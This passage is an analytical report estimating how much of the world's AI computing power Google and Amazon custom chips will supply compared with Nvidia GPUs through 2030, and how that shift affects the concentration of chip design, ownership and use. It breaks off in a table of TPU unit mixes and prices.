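DIGITIMES expects Google and Amazon together to ship more accelerators than Nvidia in 2027. Nvidia would still supply two-thirds to three-quarters of the four largest suppliers' computing power, because its new Rubin GPU is 1.7 to 3.5 times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as Google's new TPUs. Estimating the 2030 fleet from unit forecasts therefore requires converting each year's shipments into H100 equivalents (H100e) and adding them up.

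### Speeds of the 2027 chips

The table gives each chip's peak dense 8-bit speed in trillions of operations per second, its H100e, and its memory bandwidth in terabytes per second.

| Chip | 8-bit speed | H100e | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 17,500 | 8.8 | 19.2 |
| Google TPU 8t | about 6,300 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Google TPU 8i | about 5,050 or 10,100 | 2.6 or 5.1 | 8.6 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2,520 | 1.3 | 4.9 |
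| Huawei Ascend 910C | not used | almost 0.8 | not used |

NVIDIA labels Rubin's 8-bit speed as dense. The better-known figure of 50,000 trillion operations per second is a 4-bit speed that assumes sparsity. SemiAnalysis puts Rubin's dense 8-bit speed at about 3.5 times the GB200's, which also gives nearly 8.8 H100e. The speed of Amazon's chip comes from AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025), and AWS's technical documentation confirms that it is dense.

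Google's speeds are less certain. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, give only 4-bit speeds, 12,600 trillion operations per second for the TPU 8t and 10,100 trillion for the TPU 8i. They say that native 4-bit arithmetic doubles the throughput of the 8t's matrix unit, so the 8t's 8-bit speed should be about half its 4-bit speed. The same rule would give the 8i about 5,050 trillion. However, heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports 11.6 million trillion 8-bit operations per second for a full system of 1,152 TPU 8i chips, or about 10,100 trillion per chip, the same as the 4-bit speed. Either the 8i runs both formats equally fast or the system figure is mislabeled. The calculations below use both values and call them the slow and fast 8i.

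Google's comparisons with its previous chip can also mislead. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* claims that a TPU 8t pod has nearly three times the computing power of a TPU v7 pod, but this compares the 8t's 4-bit speed with the v7's 8-bit speed. When both run at 8 bits, a pod of 9,600 TPU 8t chips is only about 1.4 times as fast as a pod of 9,216 TPU v7s.

For Huawei, the calculation uses the speed of the 910C, its main chip in 2025, which is probably slower than the chips it will ship in 2027. Doubling the assumed speed would lower the custom share by only about half a percentage point.

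### The same shipments in units, dollars and H100e

DIGITIMES's October forecast gives the number of chips from each supplier, and udn reports which generations it expects. Nvidia's main products in 2027 will be the Rubin R200 and R300. TSMC's 4-nanometre process, which makes the older B300, will account for only 3.8% of all accelerators, or 0.99 million. Even if all of those are B300s, at least 8.11 million of Nvidia's 9.10 million chips will be Rubins. Assuming that half of Google's TPUs are 8t and half are 8i:

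Nvidia: 8.11 million × 8.84 + 0.99 million × 2.5 ≈ 74 million H100e

Google, slow 8i: 8.01 million × 2.87 ≈ 23 million H100e

Google, fast 8i: 8.01 million × 4.14 ≈ 33 million H100e

Amazon: 2.55 million × 1.27 ≈ 3.2 million H100e

Huawei: 2.10 million × 0.78 ≈ 1.6 million H100e

Prices for most of these chips are unknown, so the dollar column uses stand-in prices: $43,500 for Nvidia (the middle of the GB300 range), $12,000 for Google (the TPU v7), $4,000 for Amazon (the Trainium2) and $8,500 for Huawei (Cambricon's average price). Percentages are shares of the four suppliers' total.

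| Supplier | Units | Dollars | H100e, slow 8i | H100e, fast 8i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 42% | 76% | 73% | 66% |
| Google | 37% | 18% | 23% | 30% |
| Amazon | 12% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Huawei | 10% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| **Custom (Google and Amazon)** | **49%** | **20%** | **26%** | **32%** |

Custom chips would therefore make up almost half of the units, 20% of the spending and between a quarter and a third of the computing power. The spending share matches Bernstein's forecast for ASICs in 2027, but it would be lower if Rubin costs more than a GB300, as it probably will. At $65,000 per Rubin, with other prices unchanged, it would fall to 15%.

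The custom share of computing power would hardly change from the 30% that Epoch AI's estimates give for the second quarter of 2026. DIGITIMES expects Google and Amazon to go from 31% to 41% of all high-end chips in 2027, but a larger performance improvement in Nvidia's new chips offsets that gain. A Rubin does 3.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as a GB200, while the new TPUs do only 1.1 to 2.2 times as much as a TPU v7. Custom chips could therefore outnumber GPUs in 2027 without gaining any share of computing power.

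The table leaves out AMD and about 2.6 million other ASICs, from companies such as Microsoft, Meta and Cambricon. If AMD shipped 1.08 million MI455Xs at about 10 H100e each, and the other ASICs were all custom and averaged 2 H100e, including both would make the custom share 27% or 32%, which is little changed because the two additions nearly offset each other.

Electricity offers a rough check. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 Rubins, or 2.5 kilowatts of site power per GPU. At that rate, Nvidia's 2027 shipments, including the B300s, would need about 23 gigawatts. Broadcom plans to supply about 10 gigawatts of custom chips that year, which would be 30% of the two companies' total. A gigawatt of Rubins provides about 3.5 million H100e. Gupta and Mugazambi claim up to twice the TPU v7's performance per watt for the new TPUs, or 2.1 to 4.3 million H100e per gigawatt, so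 the two kinds of chip remain comparable in computing power per watt. The check is rough because Broadcom's figure may not cover all of a site's power, and it excludes Amazon's chips and the TPUs that MediaTek helps make.

### What could change the 2027 result

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The percentages are again custom chips' share of H100e.

| Change | Slow 8i | Fast 8i |
|---|---|---|
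| None | 26% | 32% |
| All TPUs are 8t | 27% | 27% |
| All TPUs are 8i | 24% | 37% |
| A quarter of TPUs are 8i Max, replacing half of the 8i | 29% | 38% |
| A quarter of Rubins are Rubin Ultra | 22% | 28% |
| Half of the Rubins are B300s instead | 34% | 42% |
| DIGITIMES's December revisions to Nvidia and Amazon | 27% | 34% |

The mix of 8t and 8i TPUs can move the custom share by almost ten points if the 8i is fast at 8 bits, but it matters little if the 8i is slow, because the two chips then have similar 8-bit speeds. Comparing the chips at 4 bits avoids this uncertainty, since Google publishes that speed for both TPUs. Rubin's dense 4-bit speed is 35,000 trillion operations per second, twice its 8-bit speed, so the split between Rubins and TPUs is the same as the 8-bit split if the 8i is slow.

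Google and Nvidia also plan larger chips. Google Cloud says the TPU 8i Max will have double the computing power and memory bandwidth of the 8i, but lists it as "coming soon". Wccftech's *NVIDIA Rubin Rubin Ultra next gen Vera CPUs next year* reports that Rubin Ultra is planned to perform 100,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, twice as many as Rubin. DIGITIMES's "R300" may be Rubin Ultra, although Nvidia's plans may have changed. If each larger chip made up a quarter of its company's new chips, their effects on the custom share would mostly cancel, leaving it at 25% or 33%.

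Rubin's schedule matters more than any of these. The four suppliers' forecast shipments for 2027 total 102 to 112 million H100e. Shipments in 2026 were probably about 28 million, if growth continued at the recent rate of 2.5 times a year in the second half, so the forecast implies that shipments will nearly quadruple in 2027. Nvidia may well ship fewer Rubins and more B300s than DIGITIMES expects, or a lack of electricity may delay some Rubins. If B300s replaced half of the Rubins, custom chips' share would rise by eight to ten percentage points without any increase in the number of custom chips.

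Memory bandwidth gives a result near the top of the main range. Huawei's effect is small, so this comparison covers only the other three suppliers:

Nvidia: 8.11 million × 19.2 + 0.99 million × 8 ≈ 164 million terabytes per second

Google: 8.01 million × 7.56 ≈ 61 million

Amazon: 2.55 million × 4.9 ≈ 12 million

Custom share: 73 ÷ 237 ≈ 31%

The 8i contributes much of this because Google gave it more memory bandwidth per operation, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). For every trillion 4-bit operations, the 8i can fetch 0.85 gigabytes from memory, compared with 0.52 for the 8t and 0.55 for Rubin. The custom share of bandwidth would be 33% if all of Google's TPUs were 8i and 28% if all were 8t.

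Nvidia's bandwidth figure for Rubin has changed since January, when Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gave it as 22 terabytes per second, 15% more than Nvidia lists now. Using the earlier figure would have put the custom share at 28%. udn reports that Nvidia may give some Rubin Ultra chips less memory because HBM is scarce.

Vendors' own inference figures, by contrast, suggest that Nvidia's lead could be larger in some inference work. Nvidia projects that Rubin will cut the cost per token to a tenth of the GB200's, while Google claims that the 8i does up to 80% more work per dollar than the TPU v7. Each company chose the conditions for its comparison, and Nvidia's figure is for one model at a demanding response speed. These claims can't be converted into shares of the fleet.

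### From yearly shipments to the fleet

The custom share of the fleet is an average of the custom shares of each year's shipments, weighted by how much computing power shipped that year:

Fleet share = (C₁ × s₁ + C₂ × s₂ + … ) ÷ (C₁ + C₂ + … )

C is the computing power shipped in a year and s is the custom share of it. If shipments grow by a constant factor g each year, the latest two years make up 1 − 1/g² of everything ever shipped:

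- At g = 3, the last two years make up 89%.
- At g = 2, they make up 75%.
- At g = 1.4, they make up 49%.

The 23% custom share at the end of 2025 therefore has little effect on the result for 2030. If shipments were 28 million H100e in 2026 and doubled every year after that, the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would be just over 2% of the 2030 fleet, and shipments in 2030 would be half of it. Raising the starting share from 23% to 29%, the top of its uncertainty range, would raise the custom share of the 2030 fleet by about 0.1 points, while raising the custom share of 2030 shipments by the same six points would raise it by three.

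Epoch AI expects computing power to grow by a factor of two to three in 2026. By its figures, hyperscalers' capital spending is growing by about 70% a year and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which gives an annual growth factor of 1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2. Epoch AI warns that spending may not keep rising this fast after 2026. If spending stopped growing, the growth factor g would be about 1.3.

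Longer-range spending forecasts suggest a slowdown. Growth from Bernstein's $500 billion in 2027 to SemiAnalysis's $923 billion in 2030 would be 23% a year, which would make g about 1.6. AMD's forecast of $1.4 trillion for 2030 would make g about 1.8. The forecasts cover somewhat different products, but they make a factor of 3 for the rest of the decade look unlikely.

### What forecasts for 2030 mean in computing power

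Most published forecasts for 2030 are in dollars. The price formula used for spending shares can run in reverse:

Custom share of computing power = d × r ÷ (d × r + 1 − d)

Here d is the custom share of spending, and r is the merchant price per H100e divided by the custom price per H100e. The table shows three forecasts at today's price ratios of 2.5 and 3.2, and at a lower ratio of 1.5.

| Forecast of the ASIC share of spending in 2030 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.5 | r = 3.2 |
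|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's Lisa Su, 20–25% | 27–33% | 38–45% | 44–52% |
| TechInsights in May 2025, 23% | 31% | 43% | 49% |
| Futurum, 28% | 37% | 49% | 55% |

Even the forecast from the chief executive of a GPU company implies that custom chips will supply around 40 to 50% of the computing power shipped in 2030, if current price ratios hold. These figures are probably slightly too high, because some forecasters count merchant chips as ASICs and AMD charges less per H100e than Nvidia.

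Unit forecasts give lower results. TrendForce's server forecast for 2030 implies that custom chips will make up just under 60% of high-end chips. In the 2027 calculation, the average Nvidia chip does 2.4 to 3.3 times as much arithmetic as the average custom chip. If that ratio still held in 2030, custom chips would supply about 31 to 38% of the computing power shipped. With the same ratio, JPMorgan's forecast that custom chips will be 55% of chips in 2028 converts to 27 to 34% of computing power.

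The unit and dollar forecasts agree only if Nvidia's price premium shrinks. At the stand-in prices for 2027, r is between 1.3 and 1.8, because a Rubin at the GB300's price would deliver far more computing power per dollar than current Nvidia GPUs. To keep r at 2.5, Nvidia would have to charge roughly $65,000 to $90,000 per Rubin. That would bring in at least $525 billion from Rubins in 2027, more than Bernstein expects for the whole accelerator market. Revenue that high is possible, since Nvidia's latest quarterly forecast is already equivalent to $520 billion a year for the whole company. Rubin's actual price will therefore be one of the most useful facts for interpreting the dollar forecasts.

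### Three illustrations for the end of 2030

The three illustrations below are calculations based on stated assumptions, and no forecaster has endorsed them. All three start from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, 23% of it custom. They assume shipments of 28 million H100e in 2026, 30% of them custom, with constant growth after that and no chip retirements.

**Nvidia holds its position.** Custom chips keep 30% of shipments through 2030. That share fits the 2027 calculation and JPMorgan's expectation that the ASIC share of units will level off in 2028, and it is just below the converted TrendForce forecast.

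**Shipments reach an even split.** The custom share rises by five points a year to 50% in 2030, about what Futurum's forecast implies at r = 2.5. Recent growth rates give a similar path. The custom share would reach 52% if sales of custom chips doubled every year until 2030, as Broadcom expects for the next two years, and sales of merchant chips grew at Nvidia's forecast rate of 59% a year. This assumes that prices per H100e change by the same proportion for both types of chip.

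**Custom chips lead.** The custom share rises by 8.5 points a year to 64% in 2030. SemiAnalysis's November revision implies that Nvidia will have at most 36% of spending in 2030. If AMD meets its 10% target, that leaves 54% for everyone else. Counting all of that as custom, and setting r at 1.5 because Nvidia's margins would have fallen, gives custom chips 64% of computing power. This case is the least well supported of the three, because the 36% is uncertain and some of the 54% would go to Huawei and other merchants.

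| Illustration | 2027 shipments | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Fleet at g = 1.4 | Fleet at g = 2 | Fleet at g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia holds its position | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Shipments reach an even split | 35% | 40% | 45% | 50% | 42% | 45% | 47% |
| Custom chips lead | 38.5% | 47% | 55.5% | 64% | 51% | 56% | 60% |

If shipments double each year (g = 2), custom chips would make up 30 to 56% of the fleet's computing power. If their share of shipments rises steadily, custom chips would need 56% of 2030 shipments to reach half of the fleet at that growth rate, or 63% if shipments grow by 40% a year (g = 1.4).

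The range doesn't cover every plausible outcome. If a quarter of Nvidia's Rubins were Rubin Ultras and the 8i were slow, the custom share of 2027 shipments would be 22%. If that share held, custom chips would make up about 22% of the fleet in 2030, slightly less than at the end of 2025.

Patel and Singh cite a projection that falls near the low end of the range, with Nvidia holding 70 to 75% of the accelerator market through the decade. They seem to mean share of revenue. Other merchants would take part of the remainder, and if they took ten percentage points, custom chips would have 15 to 20% of spending. That converts to 21 to 27% of computing power at r = 1.5 and 31 to 38% at r = 2.5, close to the illustration in which Nvidia holds its position. The estimate is second-hand, so it adds only modest support.

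### How chip retirement changes the range

Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at three to six years. With a six-year life, owners would have retired only chips from 2024 and earlier by the end of 2030, and the illustrations would barely change. With a three-year life, only chips delivered from 2028 onwards would remain. The custom share would then be higher wherever custom chips had been gaining share, because Nvidia GPUs would make up more of the retired chips than of the remaining ones.

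| Illustration | g = 1.4, no retirement | g = 1.4, three-year life | g = 2, no retirement | g = 2, three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia holds its position | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Shipments reach an even split | 42% | 46% | 45% | 47% |
| Custom chips lead | 51% | 57% | 56% | 59% |

Retirement matters most when growth is slow, but owners then have more reason to keep old chips longer, because they have fewer new ones to fill the available space and power. The three-year figures at g = 1.4 are therefore probably too high.

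A difference in lifespan between the two kinds of chip would have a larger effect. In the even-split illustration at g = 1.4, retiring only the merchant chips after three years would raise the custom share from 42% to 52%, while retiring only the custom chips would lower it to 37%. The rental market could keep old Nvidia GPUs in use for longer, but Google could also keep older TPUs in use for its many smaller internal jobs.

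## Whether custom chips concentrate AI compute

As custom chips spread, more companies will design AI accelerators, but more companies won't necessarily own or use them. At the end of 2025, Nvidia dominated chip design and five hyperscalers owned most of the chips, while no single company used more than a small part of the total. Custom chips affect concentration in design, ownership and use differently.

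### Concentration in design and ownership

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of all companies' shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

H is 1 for a monopoly and 0.1 for ten companies of equal size. Its inverse, 1/H, is the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration.

The table gives shares of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, measured in H100e. The smaller designers' shares come from Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, updated with later figures. Google's share in the ownership column comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs.

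| Designer | Share | Owner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 65% | Google | 25% |
| Google | 18% | Microsoft | 17% |
| AMD | 6% | Amazon | 12% |
| Amazon | 5% | Meta | 12% |
| Huawei | 4% | Oracle | 5% |
| | | CoreWeave | 4% |
| | | SpaceX (xAI) | 3% |
| | | All Chinese companies | 5% |
| | | Others | 17% |

Design: 0.65² + 0.18² + 0.06² + 0.05² + 0.04² ≈ 0.46

Ownership: 0.25² + 0.17² + 0.12² + 0.12² + 0.05² + 0.04² + 0.03² ≈ 0.125

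Design was therefore about as concentrated as a market with two equal companies, and ownership about as concentrated as a market with eight. The ownership index leaves out the last two rows because many companies share them. Counting all Chinese companies as one owner, and splitting the "others" into owners as large as SpaceX, would raise the index only to 0.13. The estimate of Google's holdings affects it more. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 4.25 to 5.85 million H100e for those holdings, which would put the index between about 0.11 and 0.15.

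Any move away from Nvidia lowers design concentration at first. The design index would fall from 0.46 to 0.39 if Google took ten points of share from Nvidia, and to 0.35 if Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took two points each. If Google kept gaining share from Nvidia, the index would start rising again once Google had overtaken it.

How custom chips affect the concentration of ownership depends on who would otherwise have bought the Nvidia chips they replace. If Microsoft installs its own Maia chips in place of GPUs with the same computing power, the ownership index doesn't change. If Google's share of total compute grows by ten percentage points because it adds TPUs, and many small clouds with GPUs lose those ten points between them, the index rises from 0.125 to about 0.185.

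### Whether custom chips caused the rise since 2024

Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned 63% of the world's AI computing power in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's newsletter reports the same rise as from about 60% to about two-thirds, so these shares are uncertain by several percentage points.

Only Google relies mainly on its own chips, which weakens the case that custom chips explain the concentration of AI compute. About three-quarters of Google's computing power comes from TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, while the other four rely mostly on Nvidia.

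The next table splits the hyperscalers' share into custom chips and everything else. In the quarterly estimates, custom chips accounted for about 0.43 million of the 2.5 million H100e sold by March 2024, or 17%. By the end of 2025 their share was about 24%, one percentage point above the 23% given earlier because this count includes Amazon's older chips. Google and Amazon owned all of the custom chips.

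| Share of computing power | Early 2024 | End of 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom chips | 17% | 24% | +7 |
| GPUs that the five hyperscalers own | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| **Total for the five hyperscalers** | **63%** | **71%** | **+8** |
| Hyperscalers' part of all non-custom chips | 55% | 62% | +7 |

By simple addition, custom chips account for seven of the eight points. But that exaggerates their effect, because the hyperscalers would have bought more GPUs if they had not had chips of their own. Suppose the custom share had stayed at 17%, with GPUs making up the difference, and the hyperscalers had bought 62% of all non-custom chips, as they actually did:

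0.17 + 0.83 × 0.62 ≈ 68%

On that assumption, about five points of the increase came from GPU purchases and three from custom chips. If Google and Amazon would have bought equally powerful GPUs without custom chips, then custom chips caused none of the increase.

Google's holdings show a clearer effect. According to Epoch AI, its TPUs grew from 0.92 million to 3.73 million H100e during 2025, and its Nvidia GPUs grew from 0.43 million to 1.23 million. The world total roughly tripled to 20 million, so Google's share rose from about 20% to 25%. TPUs accounted for the whole gain in share, while Google's Nvidia GPUs stayed at a little over 6% of the world total. Meta relied mainly on GPUs, and its share stayed at about 12%.

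The hyperscalers also took a larger share of Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from roughly 5% in 2024 to 7–8% in 2025, and Meta's from about 11% to 13%. Google's and Amazon's shares each rose from about 8% to 9%, so their custom chip programmes did not free up GPUs for smaller buyers. One industry analyst says Google still has to install large numbers of GPUs because it can't get enough TPUs.

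These results are less certain because the quarterly estimates leave out TPUs from before late 2022 and Amazon's chips from before 2024. Including another 0.1 million H100e of older custom chips would raise the custom share in early 2024 by about three percentage points and the hyperscalers' combined share by more than one, making both increases smaller.

The hyperscalers' share of Nvidia GPU purchases may already have stopped rising. Nvidia said that customers outside its top five led its growth in the quarter to January 2026, when the top five supplied slightly over half of data-centre revenue. If that continues, any further rise in the hyperscalers' share of AI compute will have to come from custom chips.

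### The case that custom chips concentrate power

Any company that US export rules allow can try to buy Nvidia's GPUs, but most companies can only rent custom chips from the chips' owners. Epoch AI knows of no direct sales of Amazon's Trainium chips to outside customers. A cloud company can't compete with Google or Amazon by renting their chips and reselling the time, because its rivals would set its costs.

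Smaller clouds also can't easily build their own chips. CoreWeave had about 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025, and it cites an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If "larger" refers to GPUs, those 15 companies average fewer than 35,000 each. By the earlier calculation, a custom programme with a fixed cost of $1 billion needs about 44,000 chips to break even, so the average company in this group would lose money on one even if it replaced its entire fleet.

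Custom chips also widen the cost gap between large and small buyers. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis finding that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10% less than neoclouds for Nvidia servers. At the rack prices given earlier, a TPU v7 costs 23 to 44% less per H100e than a GB200, a much larger discount that few companies can get.

That discount may explain part of Google's lead. At those rack prices, the money Google spent on its 3.73 million H100e of TPUs would have bought 2.1 to 2.9 million H100e of Nvidia GPUs. Google would then have had 18 to 21% of the world's computing power instead of 25%, and the ownership index would have been about 0.11 instead of 0.125. This assumes that the same price gap applied to older chips and that Nvidia could have supplied the extra GPUs.

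Nvidia, by contrast, has a commercial reason to keep ownership of its GPUs spread out, because a few large buyers could demand lower prices or switch to their own chips. Epoch AI says Nvidia supports neoclouds, partly by investing in them, to prevent the hyperscalers from dominating the market. About a quarter of Nvidia computing power belongs to owners other than the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX, and other neoclouds may own most of that share.

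Nvidia also supplies "sovereign AI" projects, which aim to make countries outside the United States less dependent on foreign computing. These projects brought in 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. If Nvidia lost sales and profits to custom chips, it would have less money to invest in smaller clouds, though it would also need those clouds more as customers.

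If ownership patterns stayed the same, a larger custom share would concentrate ownership further. In the illustration where custom chips reach half of shipments in 2030 and shipments double every year, they make up 45% of the fleet. If the hyperscalers owned all of these and 62% of the rest, their share would be:

0.45 + 0.55 × 0.62 ≈ 79%

### The case that custom chips spread power

The 79% assumes that only hyperscalers own custom chips, which is no longer true. *Amazon and Google Eat Into Nvidia's AI Chip Supremacy* (2026), a New York Times article carried by the Oman Observer, reports that Google's agreement with Anthropic was the first to let another company install TPUs in a data centre that Google did not own. If outsiders owned more than 18% of the custom chips in the 2030 fleet, the hyperscalers would have no larger a share than at the end of 2025:

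0.45 × (1 − 0.18) + 0.55 × 0.62 ≈ 71%

Outside sales may reach that level quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's purchases could take 10 to 20% of TPU production in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI together account for about 70% of the capacity that Broadcom plans to supply in 2027 and 2028. If those plans hold, the hyperscalers' share of ownership could fall even as custom chips spread.

Outside sales also lower the ownership index directly. If Google had sold five percentage points of its 25% share to Anthropic, the index would have been 0.105 instead of 0.125. But the buyers are already among the largest users of compute, so these sales would do little for a small laboratory. In the 79% example, the five hyperscalers and the new owners would still own 79% of the fleet together, no matter how they divided the custom chips.

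Google has also started to support a smaller cloud company, Fluidstack, much as Nvidia does with such companies. Fluidstack is borrowing to build data centres for Anthropic's TPUs, and Google has agreed to repay the debt if Fluidstack can't. Smaller clouds may survive whichever company's chips dominate, because Google and Nvidia are competing for data centres to house their chips. But if Fluidstack can borrow only with Google's guarantee, it isn't very independent of Google.

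Competition between chip designers can help companies that never buy a custom chip. OpenAI, for example, saved an estimated 30% on its Nvidia fleet. Anthropic's use of Trainium and TPUs is also evidence that other buyers can run large models without Nvidia. That evidence matters more if they can buy such chips or rent them from several companies, but so far a single designer decides who gets each custom chip.

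Amazon said in 2023 that it would invest $4 billion in Anthropic. According to the New York Times, an Amazon executive wrote privately that Anthropic had won the deal by agreeing to build its AI on Amazon's chips. An AI developer without a large investor might not get the same access to chips.

### Who uses the compute

At the end of 2025, frontier developers used much less of the world's computing power than their prominence suggests. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates, with shares calculated from a total of 16 million H100e in operation.

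| Developer | Million H100e | 90% interval | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 15 to 20% of operating compute, and that all five developers probably use less than half. The five would add only 0.03 to a Herfindahl index of compute use, or 0.06 if the operating total were 12 million H100e. Other users would raise the index somewhat, but use still appears less concentrated than ownership.

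Google owned the most AI compute, but Google DeepMind was probably not the largest user among frontier developers. Google owned about 5 million H100e, and about 3.4 million of them were running. About half of Google's machine-learning compute served its cloud business, and some of the rest ran advertising, search and other products. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used 46% of the running chips (range 32 to 67%), partly for Gemini services sold through Google's cloud.

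OpenAI and Anthropic both increased their share of the world's AI compute in 2025, using very different hardware. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold, mostly on Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic's grew almost sixfold, though its 2024 figure is uncertain, and Trainium2 chips accounted for about half of its power capacity by the end of the year. This suggests that funding and demand for a company's models affect how concentrated the use of compute becomes more than the type of chip does, though custom chips can still help a company gain share by providing more compute per dollar.

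Epoch AI uses a simple calculation to show how far this could go. If the two companies together had 20% of the world total in May 2026 and their compute grew 33% faster each year than that total, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% by mid-2031. If each had 40%, the index of use would be at least 0.32. Epoch AI calls the calculation naive. The companies would need to keep raising money at an extraordinary pace, and their growth would have to slow towards that of the whole industry as they ran out of capacity to take from other users.

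### Renting from a rival and owning the chips

A developer that rents its chips depends on the owner to renew the contract and to offer more capacity when the developer needs it. Contracts typically last about five years, so the owner can't easily take the chips back at short notice. But Google also develops Gemini, and DeepMind can't use the TPUs that Google rents to Anthropic. Google has a financial reason to keep serving Anthropic, as its supplier and a large investor in it, but might favour DeepMind if TPUs became scarcer.

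So far, rivals have been willing to rent to one another at high prices. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month, although its own SpaceXAI division competes with Anthropic. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October. If those are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is:

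$920 million ÷ (110,000 × 2.5 H100e × 730 hours) ≈ $4.60 per H100e-hour

That is about 50% more than the $2.98 Spheron charged for an H100 in November. The contract may include services that Spheron's price doesn't, but the difference suggests that owners have considerable pricing power when capacity is short. Google has to rent some compute even though it owns more than anyone else.

Renting can also limit what a developer does with the chips. When a cloud company runs a developer's models for its own customers, the developer may be unable to move that capacity to research. Epoch AI estimates that such services used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

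Owning the chips removes the cloud company from this relationship. The developer decides which jobs to run, keeps the hardware after paying for it, and can rent out what it doesn't need, as SpaceX did. Ownership can also help with security. Anthropic wants to operate its own data centres partly so that not even close partners can get hold of its raw software code, according to the New York Times. But the developer has to keep paying for the chips if demand for its models falls, whereas a cloud company could move them to another customer.

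Anthropic would still depend on Google after buying TPUs, because Google designs the next generation and maintains much of the software. OpenAI's own chip reduces this dependence, since no rival controls its design. Anthropic's leases with Broadcom fall between renting from a cloud company and owning, because Anthropic still owes payments to whoever finances the hardware.

### Dependence on Broadcom and TSMC

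The design index understates how much the new chips have in common. Broadcom works on Google's TPUs, Meta's MTIA and OpenAI's chip. Suppose Google had 25% of computing power and Meta and OpenAI had 5% each. Counted as separate designers, they would add 0.07 to the index. If Broadcom prepared all of their chips for manufacturing and the three were counted as one supplier, they would add 0.12. MediaTek's growing role in TPUs makes Google less dependent on Broadcom, but a delay or dispute at Broadcom could still affect several of Nvidia's challengers at once.

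Manufacturing is far more concentrated than design or ownership. TSMC makes nearly all chips other than Huawei's. Counting all of those as TSMC's gives an index of about 0.92, which would not change if TPUs or Trainium replaced Nvidia's GPUs.

When TPUs take up packaging capacity that GPUs would have used, the hyperscalers can use their own chips, but a neocloud that can't get Nvidia GPUs has few alternatives. Custom chips are therefore most likely to concentrate ownership of AI compute when TSMC can't fill everyone's orders.

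## How a shift to custom chips affects outside counts of AI compute

Outsiders estimate the number of AI chips mainly from sales, so chips that a company builds for its own use are harder to count than chips it sells. Nvidia reports its revenue from computing products every quarter, while estimates for Google's and Amazon's chips rely on less direct evidence. Epoch AI therefore uses a different method for each company. It is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium chips.

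### Counting Nvidia's GPUs from revenue

For each Nvidia product in each quarter, the calculation is:

GPUs = computing revenue × the product's share of it ÷ price per GPU

Epoch AI first removes the 1 to 5% of Nvidia's computing revenue that it attributes to software and cloud services. It then uses Nvidia's comments to investors to split the rest among products, and takes prices from press reports and analysts. In the quarter to January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from its Blackwell generation. At $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU, that comes to 260,000 to 330,000 GPUs.

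Outsiders can also check their estimates against unit totals from Nvidia. Jensen Huang reported 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Replacing these estimates with Huang's totals would add about 0.9 million H100e, or 8% of the 11.4 million in Epoch AI's quarterly data for Nvidia at that date.

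The Blackwell figure is the better test of the method, because Epoch AI had already adjusted its Hopper prices to fit Huang's number. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed a bug that had made its prices too high. The corrected model gave a higher Hopper count than Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed.

### Counting TPUs from Broadcom's accounts

Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, so the calculation starts with Broadcom's revenue:

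TPUs = Broadcom's AI revenue × accelerators' share × Google's share ÷ average price

Broadcom publishes its AI revenue, and its managers have said that accelerators make up 65 to 70% of it. Outsiders have to estimate the price of each TPU version and the mix of versions Google bought, which together determine the average price. Epoch AI estimates each version's price by adding Broadcom's estimated margin to the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts. It bases the mix largely on conversations with TPU experts and analysts.

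The table shows the mix for January to early November 2025, calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly data.

| Version | Share of units | Price | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | 4% | $2,700 | 0.20 | $13,600 |
| TPU v5p | 5% | $6,000 | 0.46 | $12,900 |
| TPU v6e | 87% | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |
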